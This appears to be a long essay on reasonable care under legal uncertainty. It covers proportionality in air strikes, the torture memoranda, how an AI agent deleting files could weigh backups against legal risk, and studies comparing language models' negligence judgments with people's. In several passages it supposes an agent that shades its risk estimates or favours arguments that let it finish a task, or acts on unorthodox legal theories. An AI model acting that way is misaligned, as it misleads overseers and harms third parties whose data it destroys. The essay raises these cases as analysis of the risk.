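An officer planning an air strike has to apply a standard at least as open-ended as reasonable care, often within minutes. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts that a rule of proportionality binds it.

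Under this rule, an attack's lawfulness depends on what the attacker expects beforehand. A reckless attack may therefore be unlawful even if it kills nobody, and civilian deaths that no one could have foreseen don't necessarily make an attack unlawful. Like the Hand formula, the rule weighs a harm against a reason for risking it, but it has no common unit for comparing them. People have not agreed on how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed asking what a "reasonable military commander" would decide. It conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two sides differently, and that commanders from different backgrounds would disagree in close cases.

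The commander decides. The treaty requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, and in the American forces these are uniformed lawyers called judge advocates. They work from intelligence about the target, estimates of how many civilians are nearby and what a given weapon would do to them, and the rules of engagement set by higher command. Some of those rules contain numbers. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq, commanders had needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. This threshold determined who had to approve a strike, but not how many deaths would be excessive. Commanders proposed over fifty strikes above the threshold, and the secretary approved all of them.

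A legal adviser works inside the organisation that wants to carry out the attack, which is a weakness. An American statute forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but it does not make the most senior judge advocates hard to remove. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks.

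Courts seldom review these decisions, and when they do, they try to judge them by what the commander knew. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on the charge of laying waste to northern Norway without military need. Soviet troops had pursued his retreating army less than he had expected. The tribunal thought his judgment may have been wrong but accepted that the danger had looked real to him.

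A later court tried to be more exact and failed. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina in 2011, partly over the shelling of towns in 1995. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence that the gunners had not been aiming at one. In 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre figure because the trial judges had not explained where it came from, and they overturned the convictions by three votes to two. Like Holmes's instruction to get out of the truck, the figure was a precise test that a court produced after the event without enough experience behind it.

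Most errors therefore come to light some other way, if at all. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The military defended the strike at first. Reporters then traced the targeted driver's movements and found that he worked for an aid group. Less than three weeks after the strike, the Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. An Air Force inspector general later found no violation of law. The officers had got the facts wrong, so they would have reached the wrong answer even if they had weighed harm against advantage soundly.

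### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Office of Legal Counsel is a small group of lawyers in the US Justice Department who tell the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, this power usually passes to the attorney general and from there to the office. Agencies are therefore expected to obey the office's opinions, whereas a private client can ignore a lawyer's advice.

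The president does not have to follow the legal advice of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2011 the office's acting head thought the American air campaign in Libya amounted to "hostilities", which federal law limits to sixty days without approval from Congress. President Obama sided with other government lawyers, who disagreed, and continued the campaign. Ten members of Congress sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs, so no court decided who was right.

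This is common in the office's work. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoting Trevor Morrison (2010), write that many questions about the law binding the executive branch are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning a form that a court can decide. They add that it would be hard to reason about such questions by predicting what a court would do. The office relies instead on materials such as the text of the Constitution and statutes, the past practice of presidents, and its own earlier opinions.

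Morrison's article *Stare Decisis in the Office of Legal Counsel* is about those earlier opinions (stare decisis is the practice of standing by past decisions). He found that the office seldom overruled itself. Citing precedent gives its lawyers some protection when a president wants a different answer. But following precedent can also keep a bad opinion in force, especially a secret one that outsiders can't criticise.

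The best-known failure concerned torture. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to torture people abroad and defines torture partly by "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". "Severe" is an open word, like "reasonable". In August 2002 the office's head, Jay Bybee, signed a memorandum that his deputy John Yoo had largely written. Under it, physical pain counted as severe only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. Bybee and Yoo had adapted that wording from unrelated statutes on emergency medical benefits. A second memorandum, dated the same day, approved particular techniques, including waterboarding, for the CIA to use on one prisoner.

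No court corrected this. Newspapers obtained the main memorandum in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran the office, withdrew it the same month. In December the office issued a replacement without the organ-failure test, but said in a footnote that it did not think the conclusions of its earlier opinions on detainees would change. In 2005 it approved waterboarding again. President Obama told officials to stop relying on the opinions in January 2009.

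Ethics investigators in the Justice Department concluded that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct. A senior official overruled them in 2010 and attributed their conduct to poor judgment. The department had promised not to prosecute interrogators who had followed the advice in good faith. It is hard to blame people for trusting the government's own lawyers, but the promise meant that a wrong opinion protected the people who acted on it. By contrast, if a private lawyer wrongly tells a firm to leave out a barrier, the neighbours can still sue the firm.

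### What happens without the prospect of review?

In all four practices, the advisers make an open standard usable by asking specific questions, such as whether there is a path under the tree or how many people live next to the target, and comparing the answers with cases they already know. This is good evidence against the knowledge claim, at least for ordinary cases. The advisers did not need a verdict to see that a pruner should shout before the branch falls. They made much less progress on close cases such as the barber's.

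People who apply these standards depend on review to very different degrees, and private lawyers depend on it most. If nobody could sue the fuel company, it would stop paying for advice about its liability, and it would probably stop building barriers too. A Roman jurist's reasoning about the pruner would be just as sound without a judge, but clients came to him largely because a judge might take it into account.

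Military advisers can do their job even when a trial is unlikely, because commanders also answer to their superiors and sometimes to the press. Courts can strengthen this accountability without judging every attack themselves. When Israel's Supreme Court ruled on targeted killings in 2006, it required an independent investigation after each one and left open the possibility of reviewing the findings.

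Of these examples, the Office of Legal Counsel expects the least court review, and it produced the most notorious mistake. Less review may well lead to worse advice, but these examples can't establish that. The interrogation memoranda are famous because somebody leaked them. Nobody can count the bad opinions that stayed secret, or the bad advice from private lawyers that happened not to end in an accident.

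The memoranda are better evidence for a narrower claim, that legal advice needs a reviewer who did not write it and who can read and withdraw it. The lawyers who wrote them had legal training, precedents and a professional duty of candour, and they still gave the government the answer it wanted. Goldsmith had the same training and worked in the same office, but he had not written the memoranda, and he had access to them and the authority to withdraw them. Anyone who gives an AI system one of these advisory jobs would need to give a person outside the system the same access and authority.

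## How could an AI agent decide in advance what care requires?

Suppose a company is running out of storage and tells an AI agent to delete files that nobody has opened for three years. Some of the files may be the only copy of another business's data. The agent can delete the files with or without backing them up first. Nobody has told it which to do, and it finds no ruling on a similar case.

The agent could decide in three ways. It could reason about the law for itself, much as a Roman jurist did. It could predict how a court would rule if the other business lost its data and sued. Or it could apply the Hand formula and compare the cost of the backup with the expected loss. In the research agenda at the end of their article, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss legal reasoning and prediction but do not choose between them.

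### Reasoning from the law itself

An agent that reasons for itself would start from statutes and decided cases. It might choose *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without working radios. A backup is like a radio in that it is cheap and protects against a loss that is hard to prevent any other way, so by analogy the agent ought to make a backup.

Another careful reader could reach a different answer, because American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses and have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. If it doesn't, the company may owe the other business no duty of care, and a court would not need to decide what was reasonable. A contract between the two businesses might still require a backup.

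Lawyers disagree like this all the time, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent's readiness to act on radically unorthodox conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. An agent might decide, for example, that files untouched for three years are abandoned property, which anyone may destroy. A law professor could publish this theory without harming anybody's data, but a widely used model that acted on it could wipe out records at thousands of companies before anyone could object.

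They also want a way to tell whether an agent is honestly trying to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or just defending what it was going to do anyway. This is hard with people too, since a lawyer who searches long enough can often find an argument for what the client wants. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a theoretical article on how people act when the law is uncertain, finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A model can search for arguments far more easily than a lawyer can. If its developer trained it by rewarding finished tasks, it may well favour the arguments that let it finish.

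### Predicting a court's ruling

Predicting how a court would rule ties the agent to a human authority. If the agent predicts that no court would accept the theory about abandoned files, it doesn't act on that theory, however convincing its own reasoning looks. O'Keefe and colleagues consider prediction the more intuitively appealing option.

The idea of predicting what a court would decide comes from Holmes, who wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer for doing or omitting certain things. This theory of law has serious critics. For instance, it doesn't help a judge decide a case to hear that the law is whatever the judge will decide. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even if the theory is wrong, someone who has to act under legal uncertainty may be justified in using prediction as a method.

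Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. On some readings, the bad man obeys only when he expects disobedience to do him more harm than good. O'Keefe and colleagues liken him to their AI henchman and contrast him with a person who takes what Hart called the internal point of view and uses the law as a guide for how to act. A law-following agent could make some of the same forecasts as the bad man, but it would have to leave others out.

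O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent assume that it could influence the case by bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Any of these might change the result, but none would make the conduct legal.

For the same reason, the agent should ignore many lawful advantages, such as the chance that the other business might never discover who deleted its data or might be unable to afford a lawsuit. Suppose that only one such loss in twenty leads to a claim, and that a court would uphold four claims out of five. The company then has a 4% chance of having to pay for a loss, but the 80% chance that a court would uphold a claim is the relevant figure for whether the company was careful. So the agent should assume that the loss has happened, that the other business has sued, and that the court has seen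 everything the agent knew, including its logs.

When a real lawsuit is unlikely, the agent can also imagine one and predict how a court would rule. This helps less with the questions that the Office of Legal Counsel answers, since many of them never reach a court and there may be few rulings to extrapolate from. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important practical limit of prediction. Negligence is easier because courts decide a great many negligence cases. Few people sue over small data losses, but the agent can use rulings in other negligence cases to predict how a court would treat one.

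In the United States, an agent that predicts how a court would rule is usually predicting a jury's verdict, and it still has to decide what to do if it expects only six juries in ten to call the missing backup careless. Jurors also know that the data was lost, which can make the danger seem more obvious than it was beforehand. An accurate forecast of their verdict would include this hindsight bias. The agent could correct for it by imagining jurors who judge the risk as it looked at the time, but then it would again be relying partly on its own judgment.

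It is also unclear what standard a court would apply to an AI agent's own conduct. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. Under that test, the agent could not predict a ruling from the facts of this one deletion, because it would need to know its own injury rate and everyone else's.

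The workshop report treats predicting judgments as crucial for law-following agents, but adds that the legal system also depends on explanations. An agent that reports only an 80% chance of liability gives its owner no reasoning to check. One technique discussed at the workshop is to set out a legal argument as a graph, linking each step to the conclusion it supports, so that a reader can find a faulty step. Training a model on judicial opinions may not be enough to produce good explanations, because judges often deliberately omit some of the reasoning behind their decisions.

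### The Erie guess

American federal judges already make predictions of this kind. Under *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), federal courts apply state law to disputes that no federal law governs, which include most negligence claims between people from different states. If the state's decisions don't settle a point, the federal judge makes what lawyers call an Erie guess, an estimate of how the state's highest court would rule. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) gives an example. The Minnesota Supreme Court had not expressly adopted a tort of negligently selecting an independent contractor, so a federal court had to predict whether it would. The same prediction would help an AI agent that hires contractors for a Minnesota company.

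O'Keefe and colleagues use the Erie guess to show that a prediction can be limited in what it takes into account. In an example they borrow from the law professor Stephen Sachs, a federal judge could not properly base the guess on the fact that the state court's swing justice is easily bribed, because the judge is estimating what the court would decide for legal reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues would place similar limits on an agent's predictions.

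Lawyers disagree about how far these guesses should depart from precedent. In *Predicated Predictions*, Clerkin (2021) uses the term "deviating Erie guess" for a prediction that a state's highest court will depart from one of its own earlier decisions. Clerkin reasons that if a federal court must apply the law as the state court would, it must also change the law when the state court would.

An agent should be much slower to do this than a federal trial judge. The judge gives reasons for a guess, and the losing side can appeal, but an agent may act on its guess within seconds. Predicting that courts will start to demand more care is less dangerous. If an agent had run a towing line in 1928 and wrongly guessed that courts would insist on radios, the owners would have lost the price of a few radios.

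*WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts' "Erie Guessing" About State Law* (2025) announces a brief in which the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that federal judges should follow what a state's highest court has declared rather than guess what it would say. An agent that worked this way would avoid eccentric theories, but it would have no guidance where no court had ruled. If it took the lack of a ruling as permission, it would skip every precaution that no court had demanded.

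In *Making State Law in Federal Court*, Glassman argues that telling federal judges to predict has been unhelpful and has tended to confuse them, and that they must exercise their own independent judgment. This seems right about new questions. To guess what a good court would decide, a judge has to work out which answer has the best legal reasons, and an agent reasoning for itself would do much the same. Prediction is still a useful check because it makes the agent ask whether any judge would accept its answer, which should stop it from acting on the theory about abandoned files.

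The Erie comparison covers only part of the agent's problem. A state's highest court mostly decides questions of law, such as whether a company owes other businesses a duty to protect their data. A jury usually decides whether leaving out a particular backup broke that duty, and an Erie guess is little help with that question.

### Weighing the costs and risks

Suppose that backing up the files would cost $200. The agent estimates a 1% chance that deleting them without a backup would destroy a third party's data, and it puts the loss at $50,000. The expected loss is

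$$0.01 \times \$50{,}000 = \$500$$

This is more than $200, so under the Hand formula reasonable care requires the backup.

The answer changes when the probability falls below $200 ÷ $50,000, or 0.4%. If the agent had estimated 0.3%, the expected loss would have been $150, and it could have gone ahead without a backup. The decision therefore depends on whether deletions like this one destroy someone's data three times in a thousand or ten times in a thousand. Probably nobody could tell these rates apart by looking at a list of old folders. An agent could also justify skipping the backup by slightly lowering its estimate, and a person reading its reasoning might see nothing wrong.

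Developers could guard against this by having the agent record its estimate before it looks up the price of a backup. They could also compare the estimates with results, since copies of one agent may make ten thousand deletions in a month, while an office worker may delete another firm's data once in a career. If the company backs up a sample of the files, requests to restore them will show how often the agent's estimates are wrong, and no one will lose the sampled data.

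Better estimates won't fix every problem with the calculation. The agent can only compare the precautions it thinks of. It compared a backup with doing nothing, but it could perhaps have moved the files to a holding folder for sixty days, at a cost of $10, and then deleted whatever nobody had missed. The formula also doesn't determine whether the company owes the other business a duty. Finally, it requires a price for what might be lost, and although $50,000 may be fair for a set of sales records, there is no agreed price for a family's only photographs.

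### How an uncertain standard distorts care

So far the agent has counted the third party's loss in full, but its owner might prefer it to count only what the company expects to pay. If the law required the efficient amount of care and everyone knew exactly what that was, both methods would lead to the same choice, because meeting the standard would also be cheapest for the company.

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out what happens when people have to guess at the legal standard. In the invented example below, a company chooses among three levels of care and pays for all the harm if a court finds that it took too little care.

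| Spent on care | Expected harm to others | Total cost to everyone | Chance of liability for the harm | Company's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $500 | 0.9 | $460 |
| $200 | $250 | $450 | 0.5 | $325 |
| $300 | $180 | $480 | 0.05 | $309 |

The total cost is lowest if the company spends $200 on care, but the company's own expected cost is lowest if it spends $300. The last $100 prevents only $70 of harm, but the company spends it because doing so cuts its expected damages by $116, from $125 to $9. About $35 of that saving comes from causing less harm, and $81 from being less likely to have to pay for the harm that remains.

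Uncertainty can also lead to too little care. Suppose most victims never find out who harmed them, so the company has a 30% chance of liability whatever it does. Its expected cost is now $220 if it spends $100, $275 if it spends $200 and $354 if it spends $300. It will spend $100, and the people it puts at risk will bear most of the $400 in expected harm.

Calfee and Craswell give a general condition for which way the distortion goes. Let *x* be the amount of danger the company creates, *L(x)* the expected harm at that level, and *F(x)* the chance that a court will find the company liable. At the level that is best for society, *x\**, a small increase in danger changes the company's expected profit at the rate

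$$[1 - F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for. The part after it is the increase in the chance of liability, multiplied by all the harm the company would then have to pay for. The company will take too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

Calfee and Craswell show that mistakes by courts don't cancel out, even if courts are as likely to demand too much care as too little. When the possible standards are spread evenly around the right one, companies will tend to be overcautious unless the best level of danger is close to zero. Companies that dislike risk will be more cautious still.

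Overcaution also depends on how courts calculate damages. Suppose a court charged the company only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Raising its spending from $200 to $300 would then save it only $35 in expected damages, so it would stop at $200. Calfee and Craswell show that under this rule an uncertain standard can never make a company too careful, though it may still make it too careless. They note that courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for the whole accident when better care would only have made it less likely. A missing backup would probably be such a case, since the business either loses its data or keeps it.

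Later economists credit Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) with finding that uncertainty can lead people to take either more care or less. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a company may respond to greater uncertainty with slightly more or slightly less care, and that it gains very little by adjusting. The company is hurt more by the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove of what it did. They suggest this is why large, well-advised corporations sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear.

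### Whose costs should the agent count?

A law-following agent should start from the total cost to everyone, which in the table means spending $200. The company's own expected cost is lower whenever victims are unlikely to sue. An agent that treated this as a reason to take less care would be reasoning like the bad man.

But the agent should treat $200 as a minimum. If the company wants to spend $300 to protect itself from lawsuits, it breaks no law and the people at risk are safer, so a loyal agent can do as it is told, though it should mention that the law probably doesn't require the extra $100. The exception is when extra caution endangers somebody else. For example, delaying an urgent security update to make a second backup may leave thousands of customers exposed. If the company wants to spend only $100 because most victims never sue, the agent should refuse to go ahead with so little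 care.

The option with the lowest total cost is only an estimate of what the law requires, since jurors may care about other things. The agent can check its figures by predicting what juries would decide. If it calculates that a backup is unnecessary but expects most juries to disagree after seeing all the evidence, it should normally make the backup, because its figures may be wrong and an unnecessary backup costs at most $200. Legal reasoning is better for finding out whether a statute or contract settles the matter regardless of cost.

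### How sure must the agent be, and when should it ask a human?

An agent that stopped at every legal doubt would be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply. According to Lawfare, developers already have to avoid both refusing too much and refusing too little.

A single threshold, such as 95% confidence that an action is lawful, would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. In the deletion example, suppose the agent knows that the chance of destroying someone's data is either 0.3% or 1% but is unsure which. If 0.3% is correct, a backup costs $200 to prevent an expected loss of $150, which wastes $50. If 1% is correct, leaving out the backup means an expected loss of $500, which is $300 worse than paying for it. The agent should go without the backup only if

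$$p < \frac{W}{W + E}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the precaution is needed, *W* is the amount wasted by taking it needlessly, and *E* is the extra cost of wrongly leaving it out. With *W* at $50 and *E* at $300, the threshold is one in seven, so the agent must be about 86% sure of the lower estimate before it skips the backup. If the data were worth more, the agent would have to be surer.

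American tax law already has graded thresholds of this sort. A taxpayer who had "substantial authority" for a position generally avoids the penalty for understating tax, even if the position turns out to be wrong. Tax advisers often take "substantial authority" to mean roughly a 40% chance of being right. A taxpayer with only the weaker "reasonable basis" has to disclose the position to the tax authority to get the same protection. An agent could have a similar middle range of confidence in which it goes ahead but reports its doubts. The percentages shouldn't carry over, because a taxpayer who was wrong can pay later with interest, while some of an agent's mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

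Asking somebody is often the cheapest precaution. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the folders contain another business's only copy of the files, and a backup costs $200. An employee can say for certain whether they do, which takes $20 worth of time. If the agent asks first, it will need the backup only once in a hundred times, so the average cost is $22, compared with $200 for always making a backup. An agent that knew this and deleted the files without asking would have been careless, even if it had estimated the 1% correctly.

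When the agent is unsure about the law, it could ask a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should sometimes do this, but they also think that having to ask about every legal question would make it dramatically less efficient. People who get too many approval requests may also stop reading them.

Federal judges have a similar choice, because many states let them send doubtful questions of state law to the state's highest court, which is called certification. *Certification Comes of Age* (2020) recounts a 1960 case in which a federal appeals court had said it could not make a "confident guess" about a Florida statute. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Florida law allowed the appeals court to ask Florida's highest court. In a later case, the Supreme Court said that judges do not have to certify every doubtful question. According to *Certification Comes of Age*, the Court thought certification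 was particularly appropriate in that case because the question was novel, Florida's law was very unsettled, and the federal judges were in distant New York. An agent could consult a lawyer on much the same grounds, with unfamiliarity in place of distance.

An agent also needs to know what to do if no answer comes. Koehn Breland (2024) describes a dispute over a Tennessee law that limited punitive damages. A federal trial court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the law was constitutional, and the state court declined to answer after seven months. The federal appeals court had to guess, and it refused to enforce the limit. As a result, plaintiffs with identical jury awards could recover very different amounts in federal and state court. Unlike a court, which has to decide the case in front of it, an agent waiting for an answer about old files can usually leave them where they are.

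The agent must also ask the right person. The company can accept a risk to its own files, but it can't accept one on behalf of the other business. If the agent asks whose data is in the folders and a manager replies, "Delete them anyway," the agent still doesn't know whose data it is.

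## Do language models judge reasonable care as people do?

The agent with the old files was supposed to check its calculation by predicting what jurors would say about a missing backup. That requires a fair idea of how jurors think, and until recently legal scholars had little evidence about this. They had argued for decades over whether jurors weigh costs against risks, as the Hand formula does, or simply compare the defendant's conduct with other people's.

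### What laypeople look at

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) showed 99 Americans recruited online a standard Delaware jury instruction and asked them to judge reasonable care in four invented lawsuits. In one, a man was burned in a road accident involving a company that hauled chemicals. Trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented his burns, but the company had bought cheaper ones. The reinforced trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000, and Jaeger set their extra price at either $25,000 or $75,000. He also stated that either 10% or 90% of those in the company's position would have bought them. Each participant saw all four combinations of price and percentage, one in each lawsuit.

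Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and their confidence in it into a score from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent). The average score was 15.3 when 90% of others would have taken the precaution and 10.3 when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its price changed the score by 1.1 points, which could easily have been chance.

The dollar amounts may have been too close together to affect people's judgments. Jaeger repeated the experiment with 111 new participants and a much wider gap, so that a precaution costing $100,000 would prevent an expected loss of either $900,000 or about $11,000. The average scores were 13.5 and 13.7. Participants judged a company about as harshly for skipping a precaution that wasn't worth its cost as for skipping one that was. What other companies would have done still affected their judgments. Across all four of his experiments,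 participants found negligence in 77% of cases when nine in ten others would have taken the precaution, and in 51% when one in ten would have.

In a third experiment, with 60 people, he varied the share of careful companies from 0% to 90%. The scores seemed to rise fairly steadily with that share, without the jump at around half that would be expected if jurors were asking what most people do.

The participants decided alone, from a page of text, with percentages that real jurors almost never get. Custom also explains only part of what they did. In the first experiment, 19 of the 99 followed custom in all four verdicts, five followed cost in all four, and the other 75 did neither. When the precaution was both rare and too expensive to be worthwhile, 42% still found the defendant negligent. Some may also have treated custom as a clue about cost. If nine companies in ten buy reinforced trucks,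 a juror might suspect that the trucks are worth the money, whatever figures the juror was given.

### The same lawsuits with language models

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated Jaeger's first experiment with language models in place of people. He presented each lawsuit in a new session, which carried over nothing from the others, so he could vary the facts between sessions and compare the averages, much as a drug trial compares two groups of patients. Showing a model two versions of a lawsuit side by side would have revealed little, since it could guess which difference the experimenter cared about. Asking it to define negligence would have been no use, because it has been trained on casebooks and can recite the Hand formula.

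In half of the sessions he also had the model play a persona, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat. He planned 5,544 answers, covering seven models, 99 personas and four lawsuits, with and without the personas, and could use 5,529 of them.

The table shows how many points each piece of information added to the negligence score. "Custom" is the effect of raising the share of careful companies from 10% to 90%, and "cost" is the effect of making the precaution worth its price.

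| | Custom | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Jaeger's experiment | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Seven models, with personas | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seven models, without personas | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Mistral Medium, with personas | 7.4 | 1.7 |

The models gave custom more weight than cost, as people did. Arbel emphasizes this because legal textbooks teach the opposite, so a model that was only reciting them should have given cost more weight. But the models responded more strongly than people did to both factors. With personas, their response was about twice as large for custom and about four times as large for cost.

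The row without personas probably matters most for agents, since an agent clearing out a company's storage isn't playing a persona like Mary Alvarez. Without a persona, the models gave cost nearly as much weight as custom. That is a mistake as a forecast of what a jury would do, though Judge Hand might have considered it an improvement.

The models also differed from each other. With personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that gave cost more weight than custom. GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1 reacted to custom far more strongly than people do, and Mistral Medium came closest to the human pattern overall. A company that switched models could therefore change how careful its agent is without changing the agent's instructions.

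Arbel concludes that models are better at telling what tends to matter than how much it matters. Almeida and colleagues (2024) had found something similar when they repeated eight psychological experiments on four older models, which tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people. A lawyer choosing between two arguments may need to know only which will count for more, but an agent deciding whether to buy a $200 backup also needs to know by how much.

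There are two reasons to be careful with the result. The 5,529 answers come from only seven models, and asking one model the same thing under 99 names provides a lot of evidence about that model but little about models in general. The models may also have seen the answers, because Jaeger printed his lawsuits in an appendix to his article years before these models came out. A model in a new session can't see the scores from another session, but if it was trained on the article, it could have learned that custom was supposed to matter. Arbel accepts that he can't completely rule this out.

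### Lies and hidden fees

Arbel's two other experiments, which bring his total to nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, test whether models share some odd habits of human judgment. They are about consent and contracts, so they bear only indirectly on reasonable care.

One experiment repeats a study by the law professor Roseanna Sommers. A shopper buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other he lies about the points. People recognized that the lie about the points mattered more to the shopper, yet oddly they also said he had consented *more* fully when the clerk told that lie. Seven of eight models agreed with people about what mattered, and seven of eight agreed with them about consent. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on one question and GPT-5 Chat on the other.

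But all the models rated consent much lower than people did. On a seven-point scale, people rated it 3.7 after the lie about the item and 4.7 after the lie about the points, while the models averaged 2.1 and 2.4. Arbel suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that developers' safety training makes models generally less likely to find consent.

The other experiment used a survey by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about a $2.99 fee that a company hid in the fine print after promising no fees. They had surveyed both laypeople and legal professionals, so Arbel could compare the models' answers with each group's. All eight models agreed with both groups that a court would probably enforce the fee, that the customer had only partly consented to it and that the fee was unfair. Five models' scores were closer to the laypeople's and three were closer to the legal professionals', a split that chance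 could easily produce. Mistral Medium, which had matched laypeople best in the negligence cases, was one of the three closer to the legal professionals. A developer who picked a model because it matched people's judgments on one legal question could not assume that it would match them on another.

### How much is reasonable?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco of Duke University asked people and language models for numbers instead of verdicts. The 25 quantities included how many hours' notice a landlord gives before entering a flat and what share of its profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features. About half of the 500 human participants said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. The researchers then asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

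They found that the models did fairly well on such vague questions, and said that the models' typical answers were never wildly different from people's. That seems generous, given the median answers. People thought the government could reasonably hold an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the models' answer was 90 days. People would let an employer bar a former employee from working for competitors for six months, and the models would allow twelve. For the carmaker, people's answer was 15% of profits and the models' answer was 5%.

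Patel and colleagues see signs here that the models lean towards governments and companies, though they call the finding preliminary. Some of the gaps may instead have arisen because the models were recalling legal rules while the people were judging what seemed fair to them. Ninety days is also the period that federal immigration law sets for removing someone after a final order. Almost all the models' answers about the landlord were 24 hours, which is the notice that several states require by statute.

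An agent should know those rules. But no statute requires a carmaker to spend 5% of its profits on safety, and the question about that spending is one of the closest of the 25 to reasonable care. The models' answer to it was a third of what people wanted.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' spread was usually narrower. For a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, a typical human answer was $75 away from the median, while more than half of the models' answers were exactly $50. This uniformity could mislead an agent that gauged its confidence by asking itself a question twenty times. It would get the same answer nearly every time and treat the question as settled, when a jury might be badly split.

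Patel and colleagues also report that the models' answers look more like those of men, white people, over-45s and graduates than those of other groups. These differences are tiny. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with everyone else.

All the models in the Duke study date from 2024 or 2025, and those in Arbel's study are about the same age. Developers have since released stronger models, for which the exact numbers may well be different, but nobody seems to have published the same experiments on them.

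### What if nobody has done the job before?

If a developer fixed all this and built an agent that matched Jaeger's participants perfectly, the agent would lean towards taking a $100,000 precaution that prevents $11,000 of harm, provided that most companies take it. It would be much less inclined to take a $100,000 precaution that prevents $900,000 of harm if hardly any other companies do. In 1928, it would probably have sent the tugs out without working radios, because radios were not yet standard on tugs.

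Agents have no custom to copy for much of what they do. An office worker who deletes a few old folders probably remembers whose they were or can ask a colleague. That worker's usual practice is a poor guide for an agent that deletes ten thousand folders overnight.

Agents could also create the custom themselves. If copies of one model carry out most of an industry's deletions and all skip the backup, skipping it will soon be what nine in ten do. A juror or model that judges care by custom will then judge the omission reasonable. Human trades can drift this way too, as the tug owners did, but their members decide for themselves, and some tug owners did buy radios.

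So an agent should treat custom only as a reason to take more care. If most people in a field take some precaution, the agent should find out why before leaving it out. It should not skip an easy, useful precaution just because few people take it.

Jurors might struggle with agents too, judging by how people seem to imagine a reasonable person. For *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg at Stanford wrote 11 stories in which somebody causes harm, and listed 15 facts about each defendant's background, personality and actions. They asked 150 people to rate how normal each fact was, how relevant it was to the harm and how much control the defendant had over it. Another 200 people each did one of four other tasks. Those asked which facts would also be true of a reasonable person in the same situation picked 59% of them. Those asked which facts would *not* be true of a reasonable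 person picked only 6%. Nearly all of these were things the defendant had done, and most were abnormal and under the defendant's control.

People apparently start from the actual defendant and repair the strange choices. It is hard to say how they would do this with an AI agent, because it isn't clear what is normal for one. One juror might keep the agent's speed and ask why it didn't spend a minute reading every access log. Another might replace it with a careful clerk, who could never have read them all. Wu and colleagues tested no AI defendants. Even with human ones, their participants split sharply over whether traits such as age or temperament should count. (Whether agents should have to be more careful than people is a separate question.)

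### Before the flood and after it

All participants in Jaeger's experiments knew that the precaution had been left out and that someone had been hurt, and the models in Arbel's version were given the same information. When models match people on these cases, they match judgments made after the accident, but an agent has to decide whether to take a precaution before any accident happens.

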